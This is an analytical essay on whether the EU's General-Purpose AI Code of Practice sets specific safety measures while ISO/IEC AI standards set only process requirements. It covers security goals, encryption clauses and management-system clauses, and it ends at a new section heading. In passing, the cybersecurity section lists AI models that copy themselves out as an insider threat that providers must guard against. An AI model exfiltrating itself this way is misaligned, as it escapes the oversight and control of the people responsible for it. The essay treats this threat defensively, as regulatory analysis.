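# Specific safety measures and process requirements in AI codes of practice and consensus standards

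## The documents compared and the claim about them

Consensus standards and codes of practice both set out how a company should manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). A recognised standards body approves a consensus standard once no sustained opposition remains among its members. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should run a management system for its AI work. Codes of practice, in the sense used here, come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. The first is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (the Code) concerns the few companies that build the most advanced models.

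Codes of practice and standards can both contain two kinds of rule. A process requirement obliges a developer to have, follow and document a procedure whose content the developer largely chooses. A specific measure sets the action, number, deadline or recipient, so that an outsider can tell whether the developer met it. According to one account, standards contain process requirements and the Code contains specific measures. Testing that account requires knowing who writes each document and what legal effect it has.

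### Standards bodies and consensus

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private international organisations in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies. Their European counterparts are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, which covers electrical technology. None of the four is a regulator. Committees of experts from industry, universities and civil society draft the standards, and the national bodies vote on the drafts. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts apply to join it through their national body, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards.

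The procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026) define "consensus" as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Agreement need not be unanimous, but the process must seek to take account of all parties' views and to reconcile conflicting arguments.

A draft circulates among the national bodies for comment until the committee's chair judges that consensus exists. An objection counts as sustained only if its supporters raised it at minuted meetings, an important part of the affected interests maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. The committee's leaders must then hear the objectors and try in good faith to resolve the objection. If they fail, they can record the opposition and carry on, and the objectors can appeal. If the chair is unsure whether a revised draft has consensus,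 a two-thirds majority of the participating members who vote may be enough to move it forward.

A formal ballot follows, with different rules. National bodies have 12 weeks to vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. A draft can therefore fail with more than two-thirds support. For example, if 40 participating members vote and 11 object, the draft fails with 72.5% in favour. If a draft needs technical changes after this ballot, a final version usually goes to a six-week vote with the same thresholds.

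ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. ISO/IEC (2021) defines a management system as the connected elements through which an organisation establishes its policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. Such a standard covers how the organisation sets goals, assigns duties, documents, audits and improves, but does not specify the results it must achieve. The voting rules also allow standards bodies to set specific requirements, as ISO does in fixing the size of A4 paper at 210 by 297 millimetres.

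### How a standard gains force

A standard is not binding by itself, but it can gain force through certification, contracts or law. An auditor can check an organisation against the standard and issue a certificate that customers recognise. A buyer can make compliance a condition of a contract. Legislation or a regulator can attach consequences to following the standard.

EU product law gives standards legal effect through a set process. Legislators write general requirements, and the Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, the European body for telecommunications standards, which produces a harmonised standard. The Commission reviews the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal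 requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, the burden of proof is then on the authorities to show that the company does not conform.

International standards do not receive this status automatically. The Commission considers ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the AI Act because its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for a separate European standard. CEN and CENELEC adopted that standard, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The presumption applies only once the standard's reference is published in the Official Journal.

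As a fallback, the Commission can also adopt its own "common specifications" under the AI Act's *Article 41*, and these carry the same presumption. In October 2026 it proposed clearer rules for using such specifications across EU law, as part of a plan to cut the average time to make a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

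### The AI Act's duties and the Code

The AI Act regulates AI systems, meaning products for particular uses, and the general-purpose models that many of those products run on. A provider is a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. The strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, though the European Commission is reviewing this threshold.

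The AI Act's *Article 55* gives providers of these models four duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay";
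- to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Codes of practice are meant to supply the kind of detail that Article 55 of the AI Act leaves out, such as a test score that a model must reach, a deadline in days for incident reports or a definition of adequate security. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes. It should aim for codes that set clear objectives and contain commitments or measures to achieve them, including performance indicators "as appropriate". The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then assess whether a code covers the legal duties. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules instead.

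According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the Board confirmed that the code is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55. A provider that signs the code can withdraw its signature at any time.

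Under Article 55, a provider can show that it has met its duties in three ways. It may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published, follow a published harmonised standard, or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission will assess.

### Presumption and evidence

Following the Code has a weaker legal effect than following a harmonised standard. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by working-group chairs Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), specifies in its first objective that following the Code does not conclusively prove that a provider has met its duties under the AI Act. A signatory could therefore keep all its commitments and still be found in breach of Article 55. The presumption attached to a harmonised standard can also be rebutted, but the authority has to disprove conformity, whereas a signatory to the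 Code has to prove its own compliance.

Enforcement policy narrows this gap. In a second *General FAQ*, on signing the code, the European Commission commits to focusing its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code. Providers that do not sign must report the measures they have taken and explain how those measures satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with those in the code. It also warns that these providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that reject it. These arrangements began to matter in practice in August 2026, when the Commission first used its enforcement powers under the Act to demand information from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler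 leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The Code may also allow signatories to use consensus standards. In recital (d), one of the introductory statements that guide its interpretation, signatories recognise that they "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that those standards cover the Code's provisions. This cautious wording grants no presumption of conformity, and its practical value depends on what the standards contain. A management-system standard might cover a clause on assigning responsibilities within a company, but it could not replace a deadline it does not mention. If standards bodies produce only process requirements, recital (d) will be of little help with the Code's more specific clauses.

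### Whether a harmonised standard for general-purpose models is on the way

The Code's role is formally temporary, but as of early December 2026 the European Commission appears not to have requested a successor. Its existing request to CEN and CENELEC concerns high-risk AI systems, the law's category for products and uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. The ten areas the Commission lists for current work, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, all relate to AI systems.

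*Article 40* of the AI Act requires the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards covering all the requirements for high-risk systems. It must request standards for the duties on general-purpose models only "as applicable". The presumption of conformity would extend to these models if a suitable standard existed, but none does.

The delay also seems deliberate. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the code of practice and learn from it before starting work on standards. By that account, companies could lack the legal certainty of a standard until at least 2030. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, added a further duty to request standards, but for high-risk systems and the product laws that overlap with them.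 The provisions it lists under that duty do not include the article on general-purpose models.

The delays to standards for high-risk systems give little reason to expect quick work once a request does arrive. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a package of measures they called exceptional to have those standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. In the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's legislators named late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The process has also been criticized for its secrecy, and on 27 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

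For the next few years, the Code will probably be the main official guide to Article 55 for providers of the most advanced models, so how much it requires of them matters in practice.

### The claim and the doubt

The claim being tested has two parts. The first is that consensus produces only management-system requirements, because a text that must satisfy many national bodies and interests will require companies to run a process and leave the substance to them. The second is that codes written by experts require specific practices, because the drafters can adopt a rule that some participants oppose.

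The first part is too broad if it covers all standards, as the A4 example shows. The narrower version, about AI standards, is more plausible but needs checking against the texts. It also doesn't distinguish between two possible causes. AI standards might be general because of the voting rules, or because the field has few settled methods to write down, in which case a group of experts would face the same difficulty.

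The second part of the claim has respectable support. The Commission describes the Code as concrete, state-of-the-art practices for managing systemic risk. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. Some clauses do set concrete requirements. Under Measure 1.4, for example, signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to their safety framework, the written policy on how they assess and handle severe risks, "within five business days" of confirming it.

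But a precise deadline for handing over a document does not determine what the document contains. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal scholarship site, providers judge whether a risk is acceptable by criteria they set in advance. Similarly, under Measure 2.2, signatories must develop "appropriate" risk scenarios, whose number and level of detail also need only be appropriate. The Code may therefore be specific about paperwork and timing while leaving providers wide discretion over the decisions that most affect safety.

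*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by the Commission's own digital department, DG CNECT, adds to that doubt. It examines how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers who within a company answers for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities that a provider must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report, published more than a year after the Code, nevertheless identified this measure as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification, and supplied a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for it.

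## How to tell a specific safety rule from a process rule

The Code sets a five-day deadline for handing over a safety framework, but it also calls for "appropriate" risk scenarios. No single label fits both requirements, so the test has to be applied to individual clauses. It combines two ways of classifying rules from regulatory theory, by what they govern and by how much of their content the rule-maker decides in advance.

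### What a rule governs

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's activity at which the regulator steps in. A technology-based rule applies when the company acts, and specifies the equipment it must use or the steps it must follow. A performance-based rule applies to the output, and sets a result the company must achieve or avoid. A management-based rule applies to planning, and requires the company to study its own risks and write internal rules aimed at a public goal. For a chemical plant, these could be a duty to fit a certain valve, a limit on emissions, and a duty to analyse what might go wrong and plan for it.

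US meat safety regulation is an example of a management-based rule. Under Department of Agriculture regulations issued in 1996, a meat processor must identify the hazards at every stage of production, find the points where it can control them, and set a limit for each. It must then monitor whether it meets those limits, correct any lapse and keep records. The company chooses the limits and the methods. Inspectors can read the plan and take samples, but they do not approve the plan in advance. The department combined these duties with its own limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, so the regime contained more than one type of rule.

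The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* later divided rules differently, by whether they require a means or an end and whether they target one cause of a problem or the whole problem. This separates narrow performance rules, such as a limit on sulphur dioxide, from general duties, such as US employers' duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards.

The National Academies also warn that common labels mislead. A management-based rule is prescriptive, because a company cannot replace the required risk analysis with some other activity, but people usually use the word for rules that name a valve or a grade of steel. Some professionals use "performance-based" for emission limits and others for management programmes. Calling the Code prescriptive, or ISO/IEC 42001 flexible, therefore does little to show whether either document's rules require specific safety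 measures or processes.

Duties to report information can fall under more than one type, and Coglianese and Lazer classify them by purpose. If the aim is to inform the public, disclosure is itself the goal. If the aim is to make managers more aware of the harm their company may cause, the duty is a simple form of management-based rule. This distinction matters for the Code because most of its exact numbers are deadlines, intervals and retention periods for documents.

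### How much the rule-maker settles in advance

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes legal commands by when their content is set. He calls a speed limit of 90 km/h a "rule" because its content is set before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a "standard" because courts set much of its content later, when they decide whether a particular driver went too fast. "Precise rule" and "open-ended rule" are clearer terms here, because "standard" also refers to ISO documents.

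Precise rules usually take more effort to write, because lawmakers must work out beforehand what to require. Open-ended rules take more effort to apply, because companies and officials must work out what they mean in each case. Kaplow also expects people to follow precise rules more closely when they can more easily find out what those rules require.

Precision in this sense is different from detail. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when someone supplies those distinctions. A long clause with many sub-points can still be open-ended if each sub-point ends in "as appropriate".

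Rules that companies write for themselves do not fit this scheme well. A meat processor that sets its own cooking temperature knows the limit before it acts, as it would under a precise rule, but the lawmaker did not choose that limit. The Code often uses this arrangement, so a test for AI rules has to cover both who decides a rule's content and when they decide it.

A rule's precision doesn't depend on what it governs. Coglianese and Lazer compare two management-based rules that differ mainly in precision. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires companies to evaluate "appropriate technologies, procedures and training programs" for using less of these chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rules on chemical accidents list eight subjects that a company's operating procedures must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections, and require refresher training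 at least every three years. Rules about techniques and results also vary in precision.

| What the rule governs | Precise | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Retrain staff at least every three years (EPA) | Evaluate "appropriate technologies" (Massachusetts) |
| Technique | Encrypt with at least 256-bit security (the Code, Appendix 4.2) | Use confidential computing "as appropriate" (the Code, Appendix 4.2) |
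| Result | Keep *Salmonella* below a set level (US Department of Agriculture) | Keep workplaces free from recognised hazards (US law) |

A process requirement is an open-ended rule about management. A specific measure is a precise rule about any subject, including management. For example, the duty to retrain staff every three years is a specific measure. The claim that standards contain process requirements and the Code contains specific measures leaves out some kinds of rules, notably open-ended rules about technology.

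### Five questions for any clause

Five questions turn these distinctions into a test:

1. Who sets the threshold?
2. Could two developers doing opposite things both comply?
3. Can an outsider check it?
4. What exceptions apply?
5. What follows from a breach?

The threshold is the point where conduct stops being good enough, such as a number, a deadline or a level of risk. The text may set it, the developer may choose it in advance, or a regulator or court may decide it afterwards. Some clauses base it on the developer's existing practice. Under Appendix 4.3 of the Code, for instance, an automated security review of certain software need only match the most demanding automated review the provider uses for other sensitive code.

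A reader can find clauses that look demanding but exclude very little by imagining two developers with opposite practices and checking whether both could comply. The Massachusetts law, for example, required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals and to have a state-authorised planner certify each plan, but it did not require them to carry the plans out. A factory that cut its use and a factory that ignored its plan could both comply.

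Whether an outsider can check a clause depends on wording, access and skill. Coglianese and Lazer point out that if a rule asks for an "appropriate" procedure, neither the company nor the inspector may know what counts, and enforcement can become arbitrary. Some inspectors may even side with the companies and use the ambiguity to favour them. An outsider also needs to see the evidence, and Massachusetts kept the factories' plans from the public. Even with full access, an outsider may lack the skill to judge it. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office found that the government's meat inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate hazard plans.

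Exceptions can remove a duty, postpone it or let the company replace it with something else. Replacement needs the closest reading, because its effect depends on what the substitute must achieve and who judges it. For example, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration lets food processors use other controls if they can show scientifically that the product will be equally safe.

The consequences of a breach depend partly on what the regulator can enforce. According to Coglianese and Lazer, companies whose interests diverge from the public's will tend to write plans that minimise their own costs if the regulator cannot evaluate the planning. If the regulator can evaluate only the planning, these companies are unlikely to carry out a costly plan. Remedies range from a fine to an instruction to fix the problem.

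A clause is a specific measure if its text sets the threshold, opposite practices cannot both satisfy it, and an outsider can check compliance. Its exceptions and the consequences of a breach determine how firmly it binds.

### The Code's security rules

Commitment 6 of the Code is a good place to try the test because it contains rules of every type. Signatories must give their models and physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The main asset to protect is a model's parameters, the numbers that developers adjust during training, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the provider's safeguards. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

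Under Measure 6.1, each signatory must define a Security Goal stating which attackers it intends to keep out. Taken alone, this is a process requirement, since the signatory chooses the goal. But the goal must include "non-state external threats", which Samwald and colleagues define unusually precisely in the glossary. These attackers are roughly comparable to a team of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation, and who already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. Under the glossary, whatever follows the word "including" is a minimum, so a signatory cannot leave these attackers out.

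The definition makes a vague aim testable, because an outsider could hire a team of about that size and budget to try to break in. The Code does not require this particular test, but it calls for "frequent red-teaming as appropriate", meaning simulated attacks, and for regular external security reviews if the provider's own expertise is inadequate.

Providers have much more latitude above the minimum. The goal must cover insiders, including disgruntled staff, infiltrators and AI models that copy themselves out, but the glossary gives no budget or headcount for them. The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", which the glossary does not define. One provider could prepare for foreign intelligence services while another decides that it does not expect them. Both could satisfy Measure 6.1, although the second would have to defend its decision in light of its models' capabilities.

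A more demanding scale was available in a report on protecting model parameters, written by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. The report identifies 38 ways to attack model parameters and defines five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The strongest attackers it considers are state operations with about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion, roughly a thousand times the budget in the Code's definition. Under Measure 7.3, providers must explain to the AI Office how far their protections align with international standards or guidance such as the RAND report, but they do not have to reach any of its five levels.

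Appendix 4 is more concrete and pairs each of its 25 objectives with a method. To prevent unauthorised access to parameters in transit or storage, providers must use encryption with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. To prevent unnecessary access to parameters in use, they must authorise only the software and people that need it, and check this at least every six months. In both cases the text sets the threshold, and an auditor with access to the company's systems could confirm compliance.

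Only these two of the 25 methods contain a quantity. Others use words such as "regular", "frequent" and "periodic", and five include the phrase "as appropriate". One of those five, the encryption clause, requires providers to keep parameters "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate", where "as appropriate" could qualify storage alone or transport as well. Precision is a poor guide to how much protection a rule gives. For example, strong encryption of stored files does little to stop an employee who has permission to read the parameters while the model is running.

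Appendix 4.2 also names confidential computing, in which a processor handles data inside a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read. The clause specifies the kind of hardware environment, but providers need to use the technique only "as appropriate", which the Code defines by purpose, not by technical level. A provider could comply whether it uses the technique everywhere or nowhere, if it can defend its view of the risks, so a clause can name a technology in detail without requiring anyone to use it.

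Under Measure 6.2, even the exact figures are defaults. A provider may depart from any method in Appendix 4 if it implements an alternative that achieves the same objective. It must justify the substitute in the report it gives the AI Office when it places the model on the market. The objectives are fixed, but they are less precise than the methods. Some call for "prevention" of a harm and others for "reduction" of a risk, with no amount specified. A provider could, for example, replace the default 256-bit encryption with 128-bit encryption and argue that this also prevents unauthorised access, since nobody can search that many keys in practice. The AI Office would then have to assess an engineering argument instead of comparing two numbers.

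Providers may also phase in the protections "appropriately" as a model's capabilities grow. A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, probably because a thief would gain little from stealing it when a better model is free. However, Commitment 6 does not specify a benchmark for "inferior". A model can also become exempt when another company releases a better downloadable model, without any decision by the AI Office.

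A breach of these clauses carries no penalty of its own, but it can prompt the Commission to enforce the AI Act. The provider would then have to show in some other way that its cybersecurity was adequate.

### The control list in ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001, a consensus standard for managing information security, is a close comparison because it also combines general duties with a list of protections. It is meant for organisations of any type or size (ISO/IEC, 2022). Clauses 4 to 10 set out the management system, and an organisation that claims conformity cannot exclude any of them. Annex A lists the individual protections, which the standard calls controls. The 2022 edition has 93 controls, down from 114 in 2013, according to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*.

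An organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks against them and determines which controls it needs. It may design these controls itself or take them from any source. It then compares its selection with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked a necessary control, and writes a Statement of Applicability that justifies what it includes and excludes. The people responsible for each risk approve the resulting plan and accept the remaining risk. ISO/IEC describe the standard as a way to assess whether an organisation can meet its "own information security requirements".

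The wording of the controls also gives organisations discretion. Control 5.18, as reproduced in Dispel's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Controls*, requires an organisation to review access rights in line with its own policy. Control 8.24 requires it to define and implement rules for using cryptography but sets no minimum strength. A company could satisfy control 5.18 by reviewing access every week or every three years, as long as it follows its own policy. The three-year interval would not meet the Code unless the provider had an equivalent substitute.

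The Code is less strict on some points. Control 6.1 calls for background checks on everyone who joins the organisation, in proportion to the risks, while the Code limits them to employees and contractors who could gain access to unreleased parameters or to the systems that manage that access. Control 5.35 calls for independent security reviews at planned intervals, although it does not require an outside reviewer. The Code calls for external reviews only if the provider lacks the expertise itself.

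The rules for opting out differ more sharply. An organisation that excludes a control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 must explain why the control is unnecessary, and can base the explanation on its own risk criteria. A provider that departs from a method in the Code must replace it with an equivalent one and justify the replacement to a regulator. If an organisation fails to conform to ISO/IEC 27001, it must correct the problem, deal with the consequences and consider how to remove the cause. The standard contains no outside penalty, though a company may lose business if it loses its certificate.

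The table applies the five questions to four clauses of the Code and one ISO control. The exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one covers all four Code clauses, so the table lists only other exceptions.

| Question | Security Goal (Code, Measure 6.1) | Encryption (Code, Appendix 4.2) | Access checks (Code, Appendix 4.3) | Confidential computing (Code, Appendix 4.2) | Access review (ISO/IEC 27001, control 5.18) |
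|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The provider, above a fixed minimum attacker | The Code: 256 bits | The Code: six months | The provider, subject to challenge by the AI Office | The organisation |
| Could opposites both comply? | Yes, above the minimum | Only with an equivalent substitute | Only with an equivalent substitute | Yes | Yes |
| Can an outsider check it? | The goal, yes; whether defences meet it, only by testing | Yes, with access to systems | Yes, with access to records | Use, yes; whether use is appropriate, only by judgement | Yes, but only against the organisation's policy |
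| What exceptions apply? | None | Substitutes and staging | Substitutes and staging | Substitutes and staging | Exclusion with reasons |
| What follows from a breach? | Possible action under the AI Act | Possible action under the AI Act | Possible action under the AI Act | Possible action under the AI Act | Corrective action |
| Result | Process requirement with a specific minimum | Specific measure, replaceable | Specific measure, replaceable | Open-ended rule on technology | Process requirement |

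Codes of practice and consensus standards can overlap. To prevent unauthorised network access, Appendix 4 of the Code requires providers to use, among other things, 802.1x authentication, which makes a device prove its identity before it can join a network. This technique comes from a consensus standard of the IEEE, an international engineering association. The Code's drafters could refer to it by number because the IEEE had already agreed on the details.

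## What consensus standards require and why they favour management systems

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, including an Annex A of controls that an organisation can exclude if it gives reasons. ISO and IEC use the same clause numbers, titles and core text in all their management-system standards so that companies can run several systems together. SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee that wrote the AI standard, therefore had to fit AI into an existing template.

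### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC's standard *Information technology* (2023) applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI systems, whatever its size. A bank that buys a chatbot and the company that trained the model behind it follow the same clauses.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify its role, the people affected and the scope of the system | Which of its AI activities the system covers |
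| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | What the policy contains |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess and treat risks, assess impacts on people and society | Which risks are acceptable |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents | How much is enough |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned assessments and record the results | How to carry them out |
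| 9. Evaluation | Monitor performance, audit the system and hold management reviews | What to measure |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and keep improving | Which remedy to use |

An auditor can check that the organisation has done each of these things, but the standard mostly does not specify what the results must be. For example, clause 4 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is relevant to it, and the organisation can comply with either answer.

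Clause 6 matters most for safety. The organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and design assessments that give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. It must assess the potential consequences for itself, individuals and societies and, where applicable, how likely those consequences are. As under ISO/IEC 27001, managers then approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

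Clause 6 requires a developer to set risk criteria and consider foreseeable misuse before releasing a model, but it allows a high tolerance for risk. Suppose two developers find that their models can help a novice break into computer networks. They can both conform even if one treats the risk as unacceptable and withholds its model, while the other sets looser criteria, documents them, has its managers accept the remaining risk and releases its model.

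Annex A covers nine areas, from AI policies and data to relations with suppliers and customers. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* (Davies, 2024) describes controls for keeping event logs, managing the origin and quality of data, and telling outsiders about incidents and adverse impacts. The control on incidents comes closest to the Code's reporting rules, but the organisation documents its own reporting obligations and can exclude this control like any other. Davies calls the standard "light on detail" and warns that it will disappoint organisations looking for a complete set of rules.

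Another criticism, made in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), is that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, while the AI Act requires companies to manage risk to people outside it. The standard's text only partly supports this. Clause 6 requires organisations to assess consequences for individuals and societies, but also to look for risks that help or hinder their own AI objectives. Organisations must therefore consider harm to outsiders, but they largely decide how much weight to give it.

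A certificate means that an outside body audited the management system and found that it met these requirements. It covers only the activities the organisation included in the system's scope under clause 4. The certificates that AI companies such as Anthropic hold do not show that a particular model passed a safety test or that the remaining risk is low.

### ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO 31000 gives general guidance on managing any kind of risk, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI. Neither contains binding requirements. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement in a standard and "should" marks a recommendation. ISO/IEC 42001 uses "shall" for its main duties, so an auditor can find that an organisation has breached one, which is not possible with a guidance document.

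Both documents divide risk management into four steps. An organisation identifies its risks, analyses how likely and how serious they are, compares the results with criteria it has set, and treats the risks that need action. ISO/IEC 23894 adds that, when setting the criteria, the organisation should consider how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to keep those measurements consistent, and how several risks might combine.

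In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford-led team (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared such standards with the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta had in place that year. The team found the standards more rigorous about method. Under the standards, an organisation looks for all reasonably foreseeable risks, acknowledges the limits of its knowledge, uses several complementary techniques and checks whether its existing safeguards work. The companies mostly began with a fixed list of catastrophic risks and relied on tests of what their models could do. They rarely explained why they had chosen a threshold, or how a test result related to the likelihood and severity of harm.

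The companies' frameworks were better on practices specific to advanced AI. Some included procedures for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly address. Neither does ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on including safety in their standards. Some frameworks also mentioned third-party testing, which Ziosi and colleagues consider crucial for the risks of advanced AI but found that risk-management standards rarely feature. Anthropic and Microsoft used quick initial checks to decide when a model needed a fuller assessment, a practice Guide 51 does not cover.

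The standards partly fill the gap on incidents. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, which Ziosi and colleagues did not examine in detail, covers communication about incidents. ISO 31000 also recommends communicating with and consulting outsiders, which could include incident reports and outside tests. But a general recommendation to communicate does not specify which events to report, by when or to whom, so a company could follow it without reporting an incident to any authority.

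### Why AI standards are so general

Much of how committees write standards is not public, and many standards bodies do not disclose who proposed or drafted a standard. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), Roberts and Ziosi therefore interviewed 50 experts who write AI standards, use them or work on competing documents. They chose people in varied roles and focused on fairness in large language models. The interviews are good evidence of which obstacles exist, but weaker evidence of how much each one matters or whether it affects other subjects equally.

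The wide scope of AI standards is one obstacle. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard for all sectors cannot set a meaningful performance threshold, because tolerable error depends on the use. People may accept a content filter that misses a small share of banned posts, but not a diagnostic tool that misses the same share of tumours. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about robustness, a system's ability to keep performing well when conditions change. A committee would have to decide which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. For example, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs is crucial for a self-driving car but may matter little to a scientist forecasting the spread of a virus.

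Standards bodies could, however, write a standard for only the most advanced models, which would cover far fewer products. This would avoid only part of this problem, because people use those models for many purposes.

Even within one sector, a committee may have no agreed test to include in a standard. Many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. Developers update them often, and small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. This makes it hard to define a test that independent laboratories can repeat with similar results. Experts drafting a code of practice would have the same problem.

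Slow drafting and infrequent review also give standards committees good reason not to name specific tests, which may be out of date long before the text is revised. According to Roberts and Ziosi, ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, and ISO then reviews them only every five years. ISO has quicker routes, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own finished specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi consider even these slow for AI, and warn that the reduced scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process.

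SC 42 has 45 participating member countries and 25 observers, but interviewees said that civil society groups, smaller companies and countries in the Global South often lack the time and money to take part effectively. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another contrasted well-paid industry experts who work on standards 80 hours a week with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Large companies can also place experts in several national committees and so influence more than one country's vote.

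Some outside organisations can join as liaison members. Under ISO/IEC procedural rules, committees must treat these members' comments like those of national bodies. However, liaison members cannot vote, and their refusal to endorse a draft does not automatically count as sustained opposition.

Uneven participation could make standards more general in two ways. Companies that will have to follow a standard have reason to prefer flexible wording. Interviewees also said that several leading AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent, so committees may lack people who know the newest tests. Wider participation would not necessarily produce more specific rules. The consumer organisation ANEC helped with EN 18286, the European quality management standard, from the beginning, but the standard still translates legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified", according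 to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Attempts to include more people have also slowed the work, because newcomers reopened questions that others had nearly settled.

Disputes about values add to the difficulty. Standards bodies expect members to argue on technical grounds, but countries disagree about what counts as fair. Under the US "four-fifths rule", a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the most favoured group's rate may indicate discrimination. One interviewee said that using a system built to a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the UK. Another said that committees tend to agree on what counts as a proper procedure instead of resolving the ethical question. Such disputes are probably less of an obstacle for subjects such as cybersecurity, where countries' aims differ less.

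Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional standards bodies should concentrate on well-established, "trailing-edge" problems and write higher-level rules for procedures and management. They would leave "leading-edge" technical specifications to faster organisations, such as government AI safety institutes and MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops benchmarks. They do not want these organisations to replace the traditional bodies. Internet engineers managed to bypass ISO, but they had to agree on common protocols for their networks to connect. AI companies have less reason to agree on safety rules without outside pressure. Traditional bodies also already have certification schemes and links to regulators.

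### A bargaining example

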